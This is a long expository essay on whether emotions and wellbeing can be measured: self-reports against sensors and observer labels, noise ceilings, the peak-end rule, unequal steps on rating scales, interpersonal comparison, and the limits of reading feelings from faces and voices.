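Jodie, a young autistic woman, was waiting to speak at an event when she learned that it would start half an hour late. She was upset and began to pace. A friend told her that pacing wasn't helping and she should stop. Jodie thought it was helping but wasn't certain, so she took his advice and started making repetitive movements instead. Her wristband was recording her skin conductance, which rises when the body is more activated. Her skin conductance fell while she paced and rose while she made the repetitive movements. When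 her friend saw the graph, he said he would no longer tell her to stop pacing.

The wristband data therefore supported Jodie's report and contradicted her friend. By "power", Picard meant the power to change the friend's behaviour, which Jodie's report alone had not changed. The data come from one person on one evening, and Picard disclosed that she was a co-founder and the chairman of the company that made the sensor. The graph also doesn't show whether Jodie was terrified or thrilled during her talk, when her skin conductance peaked.

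Still, Jodie had been unsure, and many evenings of such data might teach her something about herself. Skidelsky's discussion of thermometers, which draws on the work of the historian of science Hasok Chang, helps explain when she should believe the data over her own impression. People first judged temperature by touch, so they had to check early thermometers against it. Thermometers later corrected touch in particular cases, such as when the same object feels cold to a hot hand and hot to a cold one. But if a thermometer had disagreed with touch most of the time, people would have had no reason to think it measured temperature. Chang calls this the "principle of respect".

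By the same reasoning, it could occasionally be right to trust a sensor over a person's report, provided that its readings usually matched her reports and that other evidence also counted against this one. Schwitzgebel's denial that he was angry at the sink is a good example, since his wife has watched him do the dishes many times and he has an obvious motive for not wanting to be angry. The woman with the refrigerator is a better example because she changes her own mind, and a later report made in better conditions is often the strongest evidence against an earlier one. But if a sensor's readings contradicted someone's reports for years, while she calmly maintained that she was content and lived as though she was, the sensor would probably be measuring something other than contentment.

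There is also a statistical way to compare measures without treating any of them as the truth. Suppose that on many days Jodie rates her stress, her friend rates it too, and the wristband records her skin conductance. Her ratings correlate 0.5 with her friend's and 0.3 with the wristband, and her friend's ratings correlate 0.25 with the wristband. If the three measures reflect one underlying state and their errors are unrelated, the share of her ratings that reflects this state is

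(0.5 × 0.3) / 0.25 = 0.6

The same calculation gives about 0.42 for her friend and 0.15 for the wristband. Jodie is the best judge of the three with these invented numbers, but she might be the worst with different numbers. The method assumes that the three measures have independent errors and that the state they share is distress. Her friend's errors are not independent of hers if she tells him how she feels, and the shared state might be bodily activation instead.

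*My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* recommends that psychologists focus on what they can measure, such as expressions, heart rates and hormones, because introspection is unreliable. It concedes that feelings would remain inaccessible. This approach may make sense for comparing humans with chimpanzees, but it would leave out much of what matters to a person's wellbeing.

### Labels from the person and labels from observers

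Observer labels are far cheaper than self-reports, since a company can pay strangers to label posts that it finds online. But these strangers haven't spent years with the people they are judging, so their labels may not be safe to use, even if wives can sometimes read their husbands' faces better than the husbands can introspect.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well strangers can identify a writer's emotions from a social media post. They collected 729 posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions in their own posts using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. The researchers scored these labels by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when annotators miss an emotion the writer marked or add one the writer did not. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and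 race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The language models did better, at 0.40, mainly because they missed fewer emotions. One writer introduced a pet dove with a smiley and marked the post as love, excitement and optimism, but a reader could easily take it for a plain announcement.

A low score doesn't prove that the observers were wrong. Some authors' labels looked careless, but Li and colleagues kept them because nobody else can verify what an author felt. The researchers also asked authors which emotions their posts expressed, which may differ from what the authors felt.

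In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 writers, who recorded both the emotion they had felt during an event and the emotion they expressed when they posted about it. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts. Readers matched one another with an F1 of 0.57 but matched the writers' expressed emotions with an F1 of only 0.47. The gap was wider for joy, at 0.82 against 0.58. According to *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), an earlier study by Troiano and colleagues also found that readers agreed more with one another than with the writers about appraisals.

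On about a tenth of the posts, the author's main feeling differed from the main emotion they expressed, and readers scored 0.25 lower on these posts. Authors tended to leave out negative feelings but rarely added feelings they had not had. For example, a widow might thank everyone for a lovely funeral without mentioning her grief. Readers scored 0.61 when their idea of what had happened was closest to the author's account, and 0.34 when it was furthest away. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from what authors leave out.

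Adding more observers would not solve this. When Bagdon and colleagues took the majority vote of the three readers, the score rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. A little algebra shows why. Write an observer's label as o = s + b, where s is the person's state and b is the observer's mistake. A model that learns to minimise its squared error from a signal x will approach the average label that observers give to that signal:

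f(x) = E[o | x] = E[s | x] + E[b | x]

More observers and more data reduce the effect of mistakes that only a few observers make, but they don't reduce E[b | x], the average mistake observers make given signals x. A model trained on observers' judgments therefore learns how people come across, which might be useful to a drama school, but a therapist would want to know s.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured how well such a model predicts feelings. They trained an audio model on observers' ratings of podcast clips and tested it on two other sets of recordings. In MuSE, people gave natural monologues of about two minutes and rated their feelings straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, speakers acted out conversations and rated themselves later, while watching the recordings. The scores below are concordance correlations, where 1 means perfect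 agreement and 0 means none.

| Recordings | Scale | Observers and speakers | Model and observers | Model and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE | Arousal | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE | Valence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP | Arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP | Valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On MuSE, the model predicted quite well how activated speakers sounded to observers, but it could barely predict how activated speakers said they felt. This may be partly because observers rated short segments while speakers rated the whole monologue, although averaging the observers' ratings over each monologue did not make them agree with the speakers' own ratings of activation. The better results on IEMOCAP are less encouraging than they look, because speakers there rated themselves while watching recordings and so were judging themselves as observers.

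El-Tawil and colleagues also found that predictions of valence were much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model reached 0.8 on the most personally significant monologues in MuSE. Such a model might recognize the widow's feelings fairly well when she talks about her husband, but not at all when she talks about the weather. But the same language model had judged which monologues were significant, and it may have picked the ones in which people stated their feelings most plainly.

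Observer labels can also make a system look better at reading emotions than it is. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) asked online workers to watch 36 videos of people exchanging objects with a robot and describe the people's emotions. Descriptions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860 for similarity to the workers' descriptions, while those by an older system that combined a face classifier with an object detector scored 0.771. When the researchers limited each system to a single emotion word, the scores were 0.808 and 0.799, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of Gemini's advantage came from describing the scene as an onlooker would.

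### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling on first-person labels follows from the earlier equation r = s + e, where r is the report, s is the state behind it and e is error. Assume that the error averages zero and is unrelated to the state or to anything the model can observe. The variance of the reports, which measures how widely they are spread, is then the sum of two parts:

Var(r) = Var(s) + Var(e)

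The best possible model would output s exactly for every person. It would still miss each report by e, so its score would be

R² = 1 − Var(e) / Var(r) = Var(s) / Var(r)

This ratio is the reliability of the reports. Suppose life satisfaction reports have a variance of 4 and a reliability of 0.6. The state then accounts for 2.4 of the variance and error for 1.6. A model that knew everyone's state perfectly would score 0.6, and it would typically miss people's answers by about 1.3 points, the square root of 1.6. A model that scored 0.3 would capture half of the real differences between people.

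That second model would be closer to people's states than their own raw answers are. Its average squared error would be 1.2, half of 2.4, while the error in the answers is 1.6. This can happen because the random errors of thousands of respondents largely cancel out in training. The answers become more accurate than the model if a statistician moves each one towards the average to allow for its unreliability, which cuts their error to 0.96. Researchers would need several answers from each person, or some other evidence of the state, to discover any of this.

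Oparina and colleagues used a ceiling of 0.59, which was a correlation between two answers to the same question. If the state has not changed between the answers and their errors are unrelated, this correlation equals Var(s) / Var(r), so it is the ceiling for R-squared and doesn't need to be squared.

But people's feelings change. If the widow is relieved at eight and guilty at noon, her two answers may differ greatly and both be accurate. Such a change lowers the correlation just as noise does. Suppose that 1.0 of the 1.6 in the example comes from real feelings that had passed by the second survey. A model that could detect how people felt when they first answered could reach (2.4 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.85. A ceiling of 0.6 is reasonable for a model that uses only lasting facts, such as income and marital status, but too low for one that uses a recording of the person's voice from the morning of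 the first survey.

Lasting errors have the opposite effect. Suppose that 0.8 of the 2.4 comes from habits unrelated to how people feel, such as using the top of the scale freely. A model that learned both these habits and the lasting feelings could reach an R-squared of 0.6. A model that captured the lasting feelings perfectly but not the habits would reach only (2.4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.4. A competition judged by R-squared would therefore favor the first model because it had also learned how people use the scale.

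## From momentary feelings to a wellbeing score

Suppose a model overcame all of these difficulties and could measure exactly how pleasant or unpleasant the widow felt at every moment of the year after the funeral. We would still need a rule for combining those moments to decide whether that year went better for her than the year before. To decide whether she had a better year than her sister, we would also need a way to compare the two women's feelings.

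### Adding up moments

The oldest rule is to add the moments together. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an "ideally perfect instrument" that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. The person's happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gave the idea a formal basis. It distinguishes how an experience feels from how readily people choose it. In its example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. A model that learned only from his choices would rate them as equally good.

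The area under the curve is the same integral that expressed Bentham's hedonism, and Kahneman and colleagues worked out what people must accept in order to use it. Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad must leave the total unchanged. Making any moment more pleasant must never lower the total. Replacing part of an episode with a better part must improve the whole, whatever came before or after. Anyone who accepts these conditions has to add up moments, though perhaps after rescaling each reading:

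U = ∫ₐᵇ v(u(t)) dt, with v(0) = 0

Here u(t) is the reading at time t, and the episode runs from time a to time b. The function v never reverses the order of two readings, but it can change the distance between them. If the readings already have equal steps, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8, v is unnecessary.

One objection to the condition about replacing parts is that whether a hard walk makes for a better afternoon than a book depends on whether the person played tennis that morning. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the curve records feelings, not activities, so the tiredness from tennis already shows up in the afternoon's readings. This reply works well for tiredness but is less convincing for whole years, because the formula ignores the order of moments. If the moments are otherwise identical, a year in which the widow goes from despair to contentment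 has the same total as one in which she goes from contentment to despair, yet many people would prefer the year that improves. A defender of the formula can answer that these people are counting her growing hope twice, since it already makes her moments more pleasant.

The formula also needs a true zero, set at the point where a feeling is neutral. If an extra hour scores 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, it adds to the total when the neutral point is 3 and subtracts from it when the neutral point is 5. Kahneman and colleagues think people can identify the neutral point, as they can with temperature. If someone keeps each hand in a different bucket of warm water, eventually neither hand feels hot or cold, even though one bucket is warmer, so different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling. The choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons between two periods of equal length, because moving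 it changes both totals by the same amount.

### Remembered pain

Nobody has built Edgeworth's instrument, and most datasets contain what people remember. Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier compared patients' discomfort during colonoscopies with their memories of it. Kahneman and colleagues describe the first study, in which patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but length was almost uncorrelated with the remembered total (0.03). The average of the ratings for the worst moment and the final moments correlated with it at 0.67. Psychologists call this reliance on the worst and final moments the "peak-end rule", and they call the disregard for length "duration neglect".

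Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether a gentler ending would improve the memory. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or a modified one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but usually less painful than what came before. Patients did not know which procedure they were having. Those in the modified group rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group, and later rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9. Over about the next five years, 53 per cent of the modified group came back for another colonoscopy, against 48 per cent of the other group. That difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, their reasons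 for having the procedure and what the doctors had found.

The trial provides good evidence that endings affect memory. It doesn't show that the patients with more favourable memories had suffered more, because the modified procedures were less than a minute longer on average and happened to be slightly milder. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 for the modified group and 99 for the other. The conflict is clearer in a laboratory experiment in which 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

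The same conflict appears with two imaginary procedures in which a patient rates the pain once a minute:

| Procedure | Ratings | Total pain | Average of peak and end | Average of all minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Long | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 | 4.75 |

A model trained on memories would favour the extra minute because patients would remember the longer procedure as less bad, while a model that added up their feelings at each moment would favour stopping. Averaging those feelings also favours the longer procedure. This matters for experience sampling, where researchers often average the answers people give at different moments. An average is safe for comparing days, but it can mislead when one experience lasts longer than another.

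Average pain also correlated with remembered pain more strongly than the peak-end rule might suggest. In the 2003 trial, remembered pain had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes and only 0.10 with duration. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they remember only the peak and the end.

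A doctor could accept that the extra minute adds pain and still have a good reason to include it, since a patient who remembers the procedure as less unpleasant may be more willing to return for a test that could find cancer. But that benefit lies in the patient's future, so the sum of moments can include it too. People also seem to regard duration neglect as a mistake, since they almost always choose the shorter of two pain profiles when they see them side by side.

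That argument applies to brief, passive experiences that are unpleasant throughout, and Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other kind of unpleasant episode. The widow may look back on four exhausting years of nursing her husband and be glad she did it, even though she remembers how long it took.

### Whether the steps are equal

Adding or averaging survey answers requires each step on the scale to represent the same change in feeling, which may not be the case. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise this objection to most research on happiness in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019). Even if people answer accurately and use the scale in the same way, their answers show that someone who answers 8 feels better than someone who answers 5, but not how much better.

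Suppose two people in group A both answer 5, while two people in group B answer 3 and 8. Group B has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. But if the answers 3, 5 and 8 stand for feelings of 0, 5 and 6, group A has the higher average, 5 to 3. Both sets of numbers put the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers alone which ranking of the groups is correct.

Bond and Lang show that this problem is very general. Researchers often assume that the feelings behind the answers follow a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people differ. One can replace each feeling x with e^(cx), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale, and the new mean is

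e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

A wider spread now raises the mean. If group A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and group B has 0.9 and 1.2, group B overtakes group A once c exceeds

2 × (1.0 − 0.9) / (1.2² − 1.0²) ≈ 0.45

If the group with the wider spread has the higher mean, stretching the bottom of the scale can make its mean the lower one. This would be impossible only if the two spreads were exactly equal, which researchers can never establish.

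In the empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2018) reversed nine well-known findings this way. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans have not reported being happier as the country has grown richer. The spread of happiness narrowed as the economy grew. If the unhappiest people are much further below the rest than their answers suggest, average happiness has risen with income.

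Researchers can't stretch the happiness scale differently for each finding without a reason, though. Bond and Lang (2014), in an earlier version of *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, point out that if the distribution of happiness had a long enough tail at the miserable end, American women would also have become happier relative to men. The estimated benefit of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods, would increase too. To argue for the opposite result in one of these cases, a researcher would have to explain why happiness was distributed differently there.

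Satisfaction scores could predict what people do even if they gave only an order. Kaiser and Oswald found that they predict moving house and changing jobs, but Bond and Lang note that school test scores also predict many later outcomes, and everyone accepts that test scores give only an order. The nearly straight lines that Kaiser and Oswald found are better evidence of equal steps than a simple correlation. But a straight line shows equal steps of feeling only if each extra step of dissatisfaction raises the chance of leaving a job by the same amount, and nobody has shown that independently.

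Economists also used to be reassured by an influential 2004 study, which found that treating the answers as numbers or only as ranked categories made little difference. Fabian et al. (2024) show that this finding is weak support for treating them as numbers, because the standard method for ranked answers assumes that underlying satisfaction follows a bell curve. When the reported answers also follow one, this amounts to assuming equal steps between answers.

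### How much stretching it takes

Bond and Lang showed that rankings can flip, but not whether they flip under any stretching that real people's answers would justify. In 2023 Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik derived a test for whether a reversal is possible. The test divides the scale at every point and compares the share of each group that falls below the line. If the same group does better at every division, no stretching can reverse its lead. In the example, half of group B but nobody in group A answered 3 or less, so A does better at that division. But everyone in group A and only half of group B answered 5 or less, so B does better there, and the ranking can flip.

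Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which they revised in June 2026, measure how uneven the steps must be. Their measure is

C = (standard deviation of the gaps between answers) / (largest standard deviation possible)

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Turning 3, 5 and 8 into 0, 5 and 6 stretches the scale drastically, but a much smaller stretch would make groups A and B tie. On a scale from 0 to 10, they tie if the steps between 3 and 5 are about 22 per cent wider than average and those between 5 and 8 are about 18 per cent narrower, which gives a C of only 0.05.

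Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 to find out how uneven people's steps are. After rating their life satisfaction, respondents moved sliders along a line to show how they had spaced the numbers from 0 to 10. Their preferred estimate of the average C is 0.17. About 36 per cent of those who passed the attention and comprehension checks said they had meant the steps to be equal. Most of the other methods gave somewhat lower values. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units. These methods all measure how people space numbers, and someone could intend equal steps even if her feelings were not equally far apart.

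A C of 0.17 would eliminate Group B's lead, but few published findings are based on only four people. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Stretching the scale in some way could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of them, and stretching it no more unevenly than the average respondent does could reverse about 25 per cent. Plausible stretching reversed almost none of the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Bond and Lang are therefore right that the answers alone can't prove most rankings, but the well-supported rankings are fairly safe unless people use the scale much more unevenly than they report.

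Effect sizes are less certain. Kaiser and Lepinteur used data from 1.2 million Americans to estimate how much extra income would offset the drop in life evaluation associated with unemployment. Assuming equal steps, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. With a C of up to 0.20, the estimate ranges from about $187,000 to $312,000.

This affects how far we can trust a machine learning model trained on survey answers. Gradient boosting and linear regression usually minimise squared error, which treats a one-point miss as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Such a model could still be good at telling which of two large groups is more satisfied. But a government that used it to decide how much money would make up for a lost job would be relying on distances between points on the scale, which the training data doesn't contain.

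### Whether two people mean the same by a 7

All of this assumes that people use the scale in the same way. In a 2018 appendix, Bond and Lang tested that assumption wherever the data allowed and rejected it every time. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues try to correct for the differences with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, they show people circles and ask how dark each one is, from 0 to 100. Someone who gives the same circles higher numbers than other people do probably also gives higher numbers when rating their happiness.

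They found that one person's answers to these questions were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's:

person's answer = a + b × (typical person's answer)

Here a shifts all of a person's answers up or down, and b stretches or squeezes them. Suppose a typical person rates two circles at 50 and 70, and the widow's sister rates them at 60 and 90. Then b is 1.5 and a is −15. If the sister rates her happiness at 75, a typical person who felt the same would answer (75 + 15) / 1.5 = 60.

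People answer too inconsistently for this to work well on individuals, so Benjamin and colleagues correct the statistics of whole groups instead. They asked 3,358 online workers 18 calibration questions each. Correcting for scale use barely changed how life satisfaction varied with demographics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Removing both differences in scale use and random error cut the variance of reported wellbeing by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality in wellbeing within their sample came from how people answered the questions.

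When the same people answered again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variation in *a* and nearly 90 per cent of the variation in *b* had persisted. Lasting habits like these can inflate a model's R-squared.

In one check, the correction brought people's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100 closer to their actual height. But circles can reveal only habits that affect all kinds of questions, which accounted for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. Vignettes, in which people rate the life of an imaginary person, can reveal habits specific to life satisfaction, but sympathetic readers may rate the same sad story lower than unsympathetic readers do. A straight line also doesn't describe how people use the scale when they round to a few favourite numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that this rounding varies with education and has led researchers to underestimate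 how much income matters to life satisfaction. The sample was also not representative. Kaiser, who reviewed the work for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), called it a "major methodological innovation" but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The researchers are preparing a revised version.

### Comparing feelings between people

Even a perfect correction for how people use rating scales would not show that two people's feelings are equally strong. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a painkiller, which would reduce Ann's pain from 7 to 4 or Ben's from 7 to 3. Both use the numbers correctly, with 10 as the worst pain they can imagine. If the same number means equally strong pain for both, Ben would benefit more, by 4 points to Ann's 3. If each of Ann's feelings is one and a half times as strong as the feeling Ben gives the same number, Ann would benefit more,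 because her 3 points are worth 4.5 of Ben's. Her ratings and choices would be the same in either case, because multiplying all her feelings by the same amount doesn't change how they compare with one another.

Partly for this reason, many twentieth-century economists followed Lionel Robbins in studying choices instead of trying to measure feelings. Ng (1997) accepts that this made economics more objective but argues that it went too far and left the subject unable to deal with many important problems. A health service choosing between treating chronic pain and treating insomnia has to compare one person's relief with another's. If it doesn't do so openly, its budget will still favour one group.

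Kahneman and colleagues think people share a common scale to a useful degree, because the strength of a sensation rises with its physical cause in a similar way from person to person. In the first colonoscopy study, an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients later said. This is good evidence that patients and observers use numbers for pain in similar ways. But the study could not detect a difference like the one between Ann and Ben, since Ann would wince no more than Ben at a pain they both call a 7.

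The same reasoning would prevent anyone from knowing that other people feel pain at all, and few doctors would withhold a painkiller for that reason. People have similar nervous systems and react similarly to injuries, and the simplest explanation is that they feel pain roughly as strongly. Comparing large groups is also safer than comparing two people, because individual differences in intensity tend to cancel out unless they are correlated with group membership. Still, somebody has to build the assumption of similar intensity into a model, and no label in the training data would correct it if it were wrong.

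### Hausman's doubt

The philosopher Daniel Hausman doubts that solving these problems would produce a measure of wellbeing. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (Hausman, 2010), he argues against economists who want to judge policies by how happy they make people, because "happiness" is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. He also criticises the view, which he associates with Kahneman, that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures. His later book *Valuing Health* argues that wellbeing can't be measured as science and policy would require.

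Someone might agree with him because of cases like the widow's. Since her husband died, she has slept better, seen more of her sister, felt guilty and eaten dinner alone. To combine these into a single score, we have to decide how much sleep counts relative to company. The right weighting for her may be wrong for a widow who never much liked company, and it may change as she finds new things to care about.

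In *Is Well-being Measurable after All?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova replies that Hausman's conclusion depends on a demanding idea of wellbeing and a pessimistic view of existing measures, and that neither justifies so much scepticism. Whether wellbeing can be measured does depend largely on how demanding the idea is. A measure that had to capture everything that makes life good for each person would almost certainly fail, but a bereavement service may only need to know whether its clients are less lonely after six months.

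Hausman (2012) argues in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, against the philosopher John Broome, that researchers should measure the burden of disease by its effects on health rather than on wellbeing. A clinic can then record that a patient can't climb stairs, and doesn't have to work out whether this matters more to a mountaineer than to a novelist. But to rank deafness against a bad knee, the clinic still has to compare different kinds of health problem, and one obvious way is to ask how much each one lowers people's wellbeing.

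Bond also favours using several measures at once, although he told Paul (2019), a writer at Purdue University, that a single summary score is "a really seductive thing". Kahneman and colleagues apply their formula only where someone has already decided that experience is the right standard for judging an outcome. A hospital choosing between two ways of performing a colonoscopy can reasonably add up minutes of pain. The widow could not settle this way whether she should have put her husband in a nursing home, because how she would feel was only one of the things she cared about.

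## Reading feelings from faces and voices

Every wellbeing score discussed so far came from people answering questions. A camera or microphone can collect data all day without asking anyone anything, so companies and researchers keep trying to estimate feelings from faces and voices. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) gives two examples. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry. In 2020, a subsidiary of Canon fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone smiled. The doors only had to detect a smile, which anyone nearby could verify. The emotion recognition software inferred what a woman felt from the shape of her mouth, and there was no way to check whether it was right.

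### From a face to a score

A typical system works in four steps. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 study by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, illustrates the first two. A program found the face in each video once per second and discarded the rest of the picture. A neural network then estimated 36 features of the face. Thirty-one were "action units" from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movements that Ekman helped create. Action unit 4, for example, is lowering the brows. The other five included a hand over the face. The researchers averaged each feature over the whole video.

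The third step turns movements into a label. Researchers in Ekman's tradition expect an angry person to lower the brows, widen the eyes and tighten the lips, and a model can learn some version of this rule from photographs that somebody has labelled "angry". Many systems skip the action units and learn to go straight from the picture to the label. In the last step, the network produces a raw number z for each emotion on its list and usually converts these numbers into shares:

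share of emotion k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The program's scores for the emotions on its list always add up to 100 per cent, as they do for the Mona Lisa, even if the person feels none of those emotions. A score of 83 per cent happy doesn't mean that someone is very happy, or that 83 out of 100 people with the same expression would be happy.

Voice systems follow the same steps. Older ones measured qualities such as pitch, loudness and speed. The audio model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested starts from a network called WavLM, which had learned general patterns in speech from recordings without emotion labels. The model turns a clip into a long series of numbers, averages them over the clip, and passes the result to two final layers that predict observers' ratings, one for arousal and one for valence.

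Engineers can check the early steps against what is visible. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs agreed with expert coders on action units more than 90 per cent of the time when the faces were posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 competition that tested 38 algorithms on everyday images, accuracy was below 83 per cent. Programs have probably become better at detecting a scowl since then, but better detection does not justify the third step, which is to infer from the scowl that the person is angry.

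Scientists have also inferred specific emotions from facial movements. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and saw them scowl. From early studies of this kind, researchers concluded that babies as young as seven months could express anger. Barrett and colleagues point out that the babies might have been confused or generally distressed. Joseph Campos, one of the original researchers, later concluded with his team that the movements were signs of general distress.

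### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two easily confused probabilities: the probability that people scowl when they are angry, and the probability that people are angry when they scowl. Experimenters can estimate the first by making people angry and filming them, but an emotion recognition system needs the second. To calculate the second from the first, we also have to know how often people scowl when they aren't angry and how common anger is.

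For anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the review draws on an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22 per cent of emotional episodes, and the figure for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35 per cent. These results are about emotions people felt, but in some of the studies the experimenters assumed what those emotions were, for example that a snake would frighten people.

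Results outside the laboratory are similar. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed a Duchenne smile. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, and many psychologists regarded it as the mark of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

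Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a stricter version of their analysis of 76 studies. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021) found the complete expected expression in about 13 per cent of cases, and the complete or partial expression in 23 per cent. The intensity of people's emotions correlated at 0.30 with the intensity of the expected expression. The researchers concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

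*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the link is up to one and a half times as strong as the average effect in social psychology, and stronger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. It also argues that the link would have been even stronger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included certain studies, such as those of amusement, in their main analysis of happiness.

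The two sides disagree mainly about what "reliably" should mean. A correlation of 0.30 across many studies is good evidence that facial expressions are related to feelings. But the R-squared is only 0.09, so predicting feelings from faces would reduce the typical error by only about 5 per cent compared with guessing the average. A correlation of this size may be enough for a psychologist testing a theory, but it is far too weak to tell a manager how one employee feels.

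### What a scowl is worth

Most studies do not report how often people make the expected face without the emotion, so nobody can calculate from them alone how likely a scowling person is to be angry. People certainly scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or confusion. The calculation therefore needs an assumption. Suppose a camera watches supermarket staff, who scowl in 10 per cent of the moments when they are not angry. For the moments when they are angry, Scientific American gives a figure of about 35 per cent, which includes partial scowls and matches the top of the range in the 2019 review. If b is the share of moments in which staff are angry, Bayes' rule gives:

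P(angry, given a scowl) = 0.35b / (0.35b + 0.10(1 − b))

The table shows the result for three values of b, and how it changes if staff scowl less or more often than assumed when they are not angry.

| Share of moments in which staff are angry | Scowl in 5% of other moments | Scowl in 10% of other moments | Scowl in 20% of other moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 16% | 8% |
| 20% | 64% | 47% | 30% |
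| 50% | 88% | 78% | 64% |

If staff are angry 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 moments include 50 angry ones and 950 others. Staff would scowl in about 18 of the angry moments and 95 of the others. A manager who took every scowl for anger would be wrong five times out of six, and would also miss the nearly two thirds of angry moments without a scowl.

A scowl is still evidence of anger. On the middle assumption, seeing one at a random moment raises the probability that someone is angry from 5 to 16 per cent. But knowing the situation can help much more. Suppose a customer has just insulted a cashier, and half of all cashiers would be angry at this. If the cashier scowls, the probability that she is angry rises to 78 per cent. If she doesn't, it is still 42 per cent, far above the 16 per cent for a scowl at a random moment.

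### Regularities across cultures

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) describes a much larger study, in which Cowen, Keltner and several colleagues looked for links between facial expressions and situations in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. They used a neural network to classify 16 kinds of facial expression and compared its output with what was happening in the videos. Each expression tended to appear in particular contexts. For example, expressions that people read as awe often accompanied fireworks. About 70 per cent of this pattern of associations was the same across 12 regions of the world.

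This result would be very hard to explain if facial movements were arbitrary or varied completely between cultures. But the study concerns perceived emotion. The network had learned to label expressions from human raters, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Someone who looks awestruck at fireworks may feel awe, or may be making the expression they think is expected because a friend is filming.

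*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* partly answers this objection because its participants reported what they felt. The study used 45,231 recordings of people's faces as they watched short emotional videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between reported experiences. Many facial movements differed in strength between Japan and the other regions but accompanied similar feelings. This is the best evidence that faces carry information about more than a handful of felt emotions. The study doesn't establish how often a system would correctly identify one viewer's feelings, since even a weak link can show up in a sample this large.

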